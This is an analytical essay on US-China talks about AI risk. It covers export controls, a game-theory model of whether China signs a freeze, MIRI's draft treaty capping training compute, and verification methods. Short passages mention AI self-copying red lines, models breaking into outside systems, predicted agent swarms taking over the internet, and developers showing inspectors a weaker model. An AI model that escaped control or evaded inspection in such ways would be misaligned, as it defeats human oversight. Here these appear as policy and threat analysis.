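Other former officials also have modest expectations. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, replied "The short answer is no" when asked in October whether arms control was a suitable model for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

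Ryan Hass, who worked on Xi's 2015 state visit as a White House official, puts more weight on preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the 2024 official talks "shambolic" because diplomats had not settled what the meeting was for. He wants the two governments to agree on an agenda and realistic results before their delegations meet.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid negotiation. They want technical officials to exchange information regularly about risks and safeguards, without either country making its conduct depend on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". Each government would adopt safeguards because it considered them useful, much as both had their own reasons to keep nuclear decisions in human hands.

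Parallel action would largely avoid the need for verification, because neither government would rely on the other's promise. It could improve testing and help laboratories build more secure test environments. But it would do little to bring about safeguards that put a country at a competitive disadvantage. A government might hold back its best laboratories only if it knew its rival was doing the same, and that would require a bargain.

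### Common ground in documents

Kimmel took some of his topics from an earlier study by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find where they agreed. They included laws, standards, government policies, company white papers and technical reports on models. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in their original languages.

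They marked 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

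| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail under unusual conditions or that people cannot explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
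| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability |

The strong agreement was mostly about ordinary product quality. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, which matter most for the official talks. For example, some Chinese evaluators treated hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

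Similar terms can also refer to rules with different purposes. Both countries had a form of registration. The United States required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, in order to identify dangerous models. China's rule was largely meant to control information, and it required companies to file algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials who agreed that "registration" was useful would still have to decide what to register and why.

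Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities and the spread of advanced AI to non-state actors. They would leave commercial product safety to standards bodies, where companies from both countries already have reasons to cooperate. The recommendation on non-state actors rests partly on a shared interest in preventing the theft of model weights. That interest is real for closed models, but preventing theft offers no protection when a Chinese developer publishes the weights.

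The comparison quickly became outdated. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, as the researchers acknowledge. The Chinese position has also changed. TC260's later frameworks discuss dangerous capabilities much more directly than the documents of early 2024.

Even an up-to-date comparison would not show whether China was willing to bargain. The researchers left out international declarations to see how each country presents its priorities at home, and a government can require its own companies to test models without letting foreigners see the results. Better evidence would be an offer by China to take specific steps if the United States did the same. The former officials gave low feasibility scores partly because that offer is missing.

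### What unofficial talks have contributed

The longest-running unofficial channel is between Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua. It has held twelve rounds of talks since October 2019, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay in China Focus by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li. The participants found early on that they lacked common definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024.

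They also agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Brookings (2025) presented Biden and Xi's pledge in Lima as an endorsement of this principle. The dialogue may have helped by showing officials that both sides could accept the idea. But neither government publicly credited the dialogue, and Brookings has an interest in claiming influence. The pledge also demanded little, so officials might have reached it without the dialogue.

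Other results of unofficial talks have had less influence on governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, another unofficial forum, named "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The two governments have not jointly committed to these red lines. Li writes that there is no procedure for bringing the Brookings-Tsinghua definitions into the work of the American standards institute, and he proposes formal contacts with it and with TC260.

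Unofficial preparation did not make the Geneva talks succeed either, although Hass and Colin Kahl had written for Brookings a month before the talks that the dialogue's two teams would support the governments.

David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argues that it is valuable because it lets experts explore ideas that governments can deny or ignore. Some organisers therefore try to keep their meetings private. Before a meeting on military AI in Thailand in May 2024, the participants asked DefenseScoop (2024) not to publish until the meeting was over. Deniability makes it easier to try out difficult proposals, but it also lets officials do nothing with them. Kyle Chan of Brookings says official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have given a "green light" to engage.

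### Why research contacts lasted

Official AI talks stopped after Geneva, but experts kept meeting. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records an October 2025 meeting in Beijing where former officials and specialists discussed semiconductors and other digital issues. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for frontier AI.

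Li attributes this persistence partly to private funding. Foundations paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, so it did not need money from either government. Official climate cooperation, by contrast, depended heavily on support from national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. Li adds that researchers in both countries face similar technical problems, that no established international body assesses AI risks for them, and that many of them already know one another.

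Research meetings are also much less demanding than official talks, because scientists can compare tests or define a term without committing their governments to anything. But this independence limits their influence. In Washington, the people who attend these dialogues mostly work apart from those who advise officials on competition with China. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more access to officials but makes American partners wonder whether their views are independent.

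Li says research cooperation intensified during the political freeze, while Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. Both could be right if organised dialogues multiplied while ordinary visits and academic exchanges declined. Xiao reports that researchers worry that meeting could cause them trouble with travel later or harm their institutions. Only the two governments can remove those risks, although foundations can pay for meetings.

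## Export controls as pressure or as concession

Xiao Qian wants Washington to hold back new technology restrictions before talks with Beijing. Chris McGuire would instead tighten the chip controls as far as possible during talks, because he thinks China will accept limits on AI only when it fears falling far behind. Washington could also offer to ease the controls as a concession, in return for Chinese promises on safety. Using the controls as pressure or as a concession works only if access to chips strongly affects what Beijing is willing to sign.

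### McGuire's three routes

McGuire argues that no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear American punishment for cheating. He sees three ways to change that:

1. Washington could loosen the controls and let China catch up. It would then have to hope that Beijing kept its promises and did not turn its stronger AI against the United States.
2. It could tighten the controls until the gap was wide and growing.
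3. It could leave policy alone and wait for an AI disaster to sober Beijing, as the Cuban missile crisis sobered the superpowers.

He considers only the second route responsible. In May 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind and wrote that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat and welcome talks that placed even modest limits on it. He also expects they would keep their word, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and would be strong enough to retaliate.

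The claim about detection is doubtful because inspectors need access to data centres and records to find a secret training run, and a better model does not give them that access. McGuire himself says nobody could verify an agreement today.

McGuire's plan also depends on the United States accepting limits when it is furthest ahead. In September Trump told reporters that the country was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. He drew the opposite conclusion from McGuire, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. A longer lead might therefore make Washington less interested in a bargain even as it makes Beijing more interested.

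### How far behind China is

McGuire's estimate of eight months was typical in May. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in figures of six to 12 months. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

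Estimates of the gap then varied. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, though its headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Egypt Independent that the gap was three to six months and varied by task. In the same article, Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar, an investment research company, doubted that K3 came near American models in real-world work. In Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire says that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

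These figures are partly compatible, because a model can lead in designing web pages and still trail in breaking into networks. The governments' six-month figure covers only one ability, but that ability alarmed Washington the most in the spring. Trump's figure is much higher than the others, and he did not say what he was comparing.

McGuire's argument depends more on how large Chinese leaders believe the gap is than on its true size. Some Chinese engineers despaired of catching up after seeing Claude Mythos in April, and three months later K3 gave them reason to hope. If McGuire is right, K3 should have made Beijing less willing to accept limits. The record since July doesn't show whether it did, because the incident channel China agreed to in September imposes no limits.

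K3 also makes it less certain that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 months. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports an argument that Moonshot built its own training software because it was short of chips. On that view, a small, skilled laboratory can train a frontier model with less computing power, even if it cannot serve the model to many users. Dylan Patel, who founded the hardware analysis firm SemiAnalysis, agrees that talent and research made up for much of the shortage. If so, chip controls may hurt Chinese companies' sales more than their research. They would also do less for safety, since a developer that publishes its weights need only train a dangerous model once for others to run it on their own chips.

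### Where China's computing power comes from

McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms have. This excludes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent in other countries or smuggle, and he wants to close off all three sources.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much China depends on two of them. Before the latest American rule, it forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Perfect enforcement would therefore remove about two fifths of the supply China was expected to have. That is a severe loss, but neither this forecast nor the 2% figure shows how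 many months it would add to the gap. McGuire does not explain how he arrived at 18 or 24 months.

The rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November targets both sources. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced American chips in any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, even through an intermediary. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most concern both governments. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of smuggling. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United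 States, presumably because American officials can watch them more easily there.

The rule's effect depends largely on enforcement. It followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese woman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The same firm could therefore both rent out computing power and smuggle chips, so inspectors would need to trace both chips and customers.

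Chip rules do much less to stop distillation, the copying of American models through their outputs, which the White House complained about in April. McGuire calls it theft but does not estimate how much of China's progress it explains. If the share is large, some of any increase in the American lead would be lost, because Chinese developers would have better American models to copy. American developers would then have to detect and block the copying themselves.

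### When signing would beat racing

An example with invented numbers helps to show when pressure would work. Suppose China must choose between signing a freeze on frontier AI and continuing to race. Let *p* be its chance of catching up if it races, and *V* the value of doing so. Let *s* be the value of a safe second place under the freeze, *c* the cost of signing in intrusion and mistrust, and *h* the harm that the freeze would avoid. China signs if

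*s* − *c* > *pV* − *h*

The left side is the value to China of signing, and the right side is the value of racing. Equivalently, China signs if *p* is below (*s* − *c* + *h*) / *V*.

With *V* = 100, *s* = 30, *c* = 10 and *h* = 10, the threshold is 0.30. If Chinese leaders put their chance of catching up at 0.5, signing is worth 20 and racing is worth 40, so they refuse to sign. The table keeps *V* at 100 and varies the other invented numbers to represent each route.

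| Case | *s* | *c* | *h* | Signs if *p* is below | Chinese estimate of *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Pressure lowers China's hopes | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.2 | Signs |
| Pressure also breeds mistrust | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.2 | Refuses |
| Pressure breeds mistrust and fear of American AI | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.2 | Signs |
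| Pressure makes second place worth less | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Refuses |
| A disaster | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.5 | Signs |
| A disaster that China blames on the United States | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Chips delivered before signing | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| Chips delivered only under the freeze | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.5 | Signs |

If pressure cuts *p*, China's chance of catching up, from 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, China signs. But if the same pressure convinces Beijing that American inspectors are there to find its weak points, *c* could rise to 30, which would lower the threshold to 0.10. China would then refuse to sign even with *p* at 0.2.

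McGuire could fairly reply that this leaves out half of his argument. He expects the American lead to frighten Beijing, and a freeze that also held back American AI would remove some of the danger Beijing sees in that lead. In the example, raising *h* to 30 restores the threshold to 0.30, so China signs despite its mistrust.

He has a weaker answer to the fall in *s*. A freeze signed now would leave China some months behind, while one signed after years of maximum pressure could leave it two years behind. China accepted the nuclear test ban when its leaders thought their nuclear force was sufficient. Leaders who thought their AI was far from sufficient might refuse a freeze that guaranteed they would stay behind, even if they had only a poor chance of catching up without it.

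A disaster that raises *h* to 40 lifts the threshold to 0.60, and a China with even chances of catching up would sign. But waiting for a disaster has a similar problem, because mistrust could also rise if an American model caused it. McGuire rejects this route because it requires a catastrophe.

### Trading chips for safety

If Washington delivers the chips before China agrees to a freeze, it improves China's chance of catching up and makes racing more attractive. If it delivers them only under a freeze, it makes second place more valuable, and China may sign. But Washington can only stop future shipments, not take back chips already in Chinese data centres. Without verification, China could accept the freeze, collect the chips and keep racing in secret.

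Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in May that the United States should again reject "chips for safety", a trade McGuire also opposes. Singer considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable too. Unlike McGuire, he thinks narrow talks about testing can already work, and he does not want to wait for a larger American lead. He points to Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests for extreme risks produced results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's.

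MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, also oppose any exchange of better chips for Chinese restraint on open-source models. But they argue that Washington, for its part, should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the aim of export controls.

China's 1997 promise on nuclear cooperation with Iran supports the case for a trade. American intelligence agencies had a reasonable chance of noticing a uranium plant in Iran, but they would find it much harder to notice that a Chinese laboratory had skipped a safety test.

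Recent sales of the H200 show another weakness in the idea, because Washington allowed them without asking for safety commitments in return. The H200 is an older Nvidia chip but still better than Chinese alternatives. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. It capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

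In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies as they try to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times.

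Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Demand was also evident in the unofficial market, where by the end of October an eight-chip server cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier.

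The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of this generation of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip for a stockpile of 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not give a reason.

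Beijing apparently prefers a chip shortage now to dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off later. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that the priority was to wean China off American technology within two to three years. The policy has limits, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, CNA reported. But if China won't take all the H200s it can already have, Washington probably can't gain much restraint by offering more of them. It would have to offer better chips, which would also do more to help China catch up.

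Washington has also been using chips to bargain for critical minerals. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the trade truce, in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting the minerals. If Washington asked for safety commitments as well, Beijing could reply that it was already supplying minerals in exchange for American restraint.

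### Whether controls prove that safety talk is containment

The Commerce Department said the November rule closed a gap in existing restrictions. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion" that suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. In the same article, Chen Hong of East China Normal University described a policy of "technological containment" driven by American domestic politics and rivalry between departments.

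Guo and Chen were talking only about chips, but other Chinese commentators, among them the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, have connected chips to the AI dialogue. Their suspicion is easy to understand. McGuire says openly that China should enter the talks with "little leverage", and he would keep export controls, the subject Beijing cares about most, off the agenda. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, also pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited by Global Times. Commerce's press release said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting.

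McGuire reasonably answers that the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements about nuclear weapons even though they never helped each other build them. A government can want to stay ahead of a rival and still want to avoid a catastrophe that would hurt both, so export controls are weak evidence that American concern about safety is insincere. But they do give Beijing good reason to examine whether a safety proposal would also keep China behind, as a freeze on frontier AI would.

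### What happened after 16 November

The day after the rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. On the 18th Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had never done for another leader, and they held their summit the next day. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. On the 24th Beijing extended until 27 January its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

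The leaders kept talking, but China came no closer to accepting a limit on AI. Three days is too short to test McGuire's theory, which depends on a gap widening over months. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, so the rule could hardly have deprived China of much computing power before the summit.

Xi also had reason to stay calm because he wants stable relations until the party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but still had a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

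Washington has not kept up anything like maximum pressure. A week after the rule came out, Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, returned as head of Nvidia with Trump's support. Trump also told Fox News that in two or three years China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Chinese leaders who expect the controls to loosen have less reason to stop trying to catch up, however strict the rules are on paper.

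China can apply pressure too. It first imposed the minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for Biden's chip controls, and in 2025 its export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors and military equipment. To follow McGuire's second route, an American president would have to keep the chip controls tight long enough to widen the gap, while American manufacturers ran short of such materials. Obama's threat of sanctions in 2015 worked within a few weeks, and China had no comparable way to retaliate.

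## Proposals to slow or cap frontier AI

Washington has to specify what limit it wants China to accept, whether it offers chips or withholds them. Neither government has proposed one. The detailed proposals come from AI company staff and researchers, and would require both countries to give up far more than anything their officials have discussed.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were referring to the growing use of AI systems to build their own successors, which they feared could soon outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. But the signatories did not say how pacing would work, according to *The U.S. and China Must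 Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Pacing could mean anything from slower releases to a ceiling on training. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training after their models broke into outside systems, but they had largely restarted it by early September.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and he wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. But he also wanted the slowdown to keep the United States ahead. He warned that the United States and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead, and called for keeping the restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China,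 according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Beijing's reply

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on 14 September. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," he said. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Amodei had combined the slowdown with chip controls, so Guo's answer shows only that Beijing objects to the two together. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

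On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, set out terms for the AI talks. It wanted both countries to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States to prove that its own companies followed the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of abilities that could cause serious harm. That is closer to a limit than anything Chinese ministers have said, but a post by a media account does not commit the government.

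The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Beijing could fairly reply that one state's law is not a national rule, and that the federal government keeps secret its framework for reviewing models.

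The think tank also says Beijing might want a slowdown because the Communist Party's first concern is to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. The party probably believes it has Chinese laboratories under control, so it would worry most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. This is an American inference about Chinese leaders, but it fits the incidents TC260 chose to describe in its September framework.

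### Washington's refusal

China cannot reach an agreement with the United States to limit AI if Washington rejects the idea, and the Trump administration has done so repeatedly. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Six days later Trump called the demands for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it, but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

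EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when Trump met Xi later that day, he called for cooperation on superintelligence, but that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Beijing has therefore never had to accept or refuse an American proposal for a limit.

Bessent's remark describes a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use one to set out the case for racing. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3.

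The two philosophers reject this ranking. They argue that racing raises the risk of disasters that would also hit the winner, including an AI takeover or a war started to stop a rival from getting ahead. If those risks cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each country would do best to match the other's choice. Neither would need a reward for holding back, only confidence that the other was holding back too.

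Verification could provide that confidence, which would address Bessent's objection but not Trump's. Trump opposes new guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. China and the United States would lead it through an executive council, which could later admit other powers.

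The draft sets two thresholds for the computing operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, it prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers may train freely.

The upper threshold is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the threshold. By October 2026 the largest Chinese model had used about 20 times the threshold. People could keep using existing models, but no laboratory could train another with that much computing power. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same computing power each year.

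To enforce the thresholds, members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities. Anyone could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, elsewhere. The limit is low because a larger cluster could reach the upper threshold quickly. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. A secret cluster of 1,600 chips could reach the upper threshold in about a week.

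Members would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could replace some visits. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, since a laboratory could otherwise keep improving its AI without larger training runs.

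Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all these measures soon. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and they propose building up to the measures in stages. This would let each country test the other's good faith before giving up much. But if the early stages consisted of declaring chips and admitting inspectors, China would hand over sensitive information before the United States had stopped any training.

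### What China would have to reveal or give up

The demands on China follow from the draft, though some of the consequences in the table are inferences.

| Part of the agreement | What China would reveal | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | How much computing power its laboratories use | New models on the scale of its current best ones |
| Approval of medium-sized training | Its laboratories' plans | The right to decide alone which projects go ahead |
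| Chip tracking and consolidation | How many chips it has, where they are and how it got them | Unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| Monitoring of chip use | What its data centres are doing, possibly including military ones | The right to keep foreign inspectors out |
| Research restrictions | What its AI researchers are working on | Better algorithms, which partly make up for its shortage of chips |
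| Enforcement against outsiders | Some of what its intelligence services know about other countries' projects | Free trade in AI chips and chipmaking equipment with countries that refuse to join |

Declaring chips would be awkward even if China intended to comply. Some of its advanced chips are smuggled, so an honest list would help American officials trace the smugglers. It would also show how many chips Chinese factories can make, and therefore how well the export controls are working.

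The research restrictions might hurt China more than the training ceiling would. A ceiling would reduce the advantage American companies get from having far more chips. The draft's research restrictions would apply to the methods Chinese laboratories have relied on to get more from fewer chips. To check compliance, members would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, so Beijing would have to let its scientists report secret projects to foreigners.

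The enforcement terms conflict with China's diplomatic positions. China would have to impose export controls on countries outside the agreement, much like the American controls it condemns. Members could also use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt another country's attempt to build superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with China's insistence on national sovereignty.

China would also gain a good deal. It would share control of the agreement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the draft's drawbacks. American companies would keep their better existing models but could no longer use their larger stock of chips to extend the lead. That might appeal to Chinese leaders who expected to fall further behind, but those who expected to catch up would have less reason to sign.

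### How each side would check

McGuire thinks nobody could verify an AI agreement today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They concede that the vast majority of methods they studied need years of further work, but argue that inspectors with enough access could do much of what the missing technology would do.

Counting chips is the simplest task. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Or a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in its replies shows how far away it is. This would not require foreign inspectors in the building, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

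Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about six megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide can supply more than ten megawatts. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 ordinary-looking buildings, and would probably accept the extra cost. The factories that make advanced AI chips are much harder to hide, since there are fewer than 20 of them.

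Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips are doing, which is harder. They could use several methods:

- A data centre keeps a log of its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of it to see whether the results match. Both countries would need a computer they trusted not to leak the other's secrets.
- Engineers restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips can still answer users' questions but cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model together.
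- A secure processor beside each chip records what the chip does and destroys itself, or its secrets, if anyone tampers with it. Engineers might design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

A developer could present a weaker model when inspectors test for dangerous abilities. Protected areas on some chips could let inspectors confirm that they are testing the right model without copying it. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government, and the tests are still immature.

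With these methods, countries must either wait for better technology or accept more intrusive inspections. That choice is particularly hard for China, which accepts inspections under multilateral rules but distrusts those run by the United States. The MIRI draft explicitly supports independent checks by both powers, so American intelligence agencies would have a recognised role in monitoring China.

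### A gap wide enough to frighten

Scher and Thiergart also describe a future in which most of the inspectors would monitor the United States. An American company working with the US government builds a system that can do almost all the work people do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country steals the system. Beijing fears that the Americans will use the system to develop far more powerful AI very quickly and threatens war if they continue.

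One proposal is for the United States and China to agree that American development will proceed slowly and that China may verify this, in order to avoid a war that could become nuclear. China has few chips, so there is little to inspect there. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible story, not a forecast, of how a wide gap could make the weaker country want an agreement. In terms of the worked inequality on export controls, the American system has made the harm that a freeze would avoid very large, and China has almost no chance left of catching up.

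The story supports McGuire's view that a frightening American lead could lead China to negotiate. But he wants and expects China to have little leverage and accept limits, while in the story it threatens war and demands limits on the United States. Washington might also doubt the threat, or respond by working faster in secret, so the same lead could cause a crisis without an agreement.

Nothing so extreme has happened. After Claude Mythos appeared, Chinese officials reportedly worried about their networks, but Beijing did not publicly ask Washington to stop training such models. Yuyuan Tantian has made a much milder demand of the same kind, that the United States start with its own companies.

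### How belief in the risk changes the terms

Governments that agreed on a cap would also have to decide when to lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers four qualities they would want in the conditions for lifting it. The conditions should accurately reflect whether the danger has passed, let everyone see whether they have been met, allow each country to withdraw, and resemble terms that have worked in earlier treaties.

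Finke assumes that governments more worried about AI would care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and would accept unfamiliar rules and less freedom to leave an agreement if these dealt with the danger. He compares this to nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and many countries later accepted a kind of international inspection they had never allowed before.

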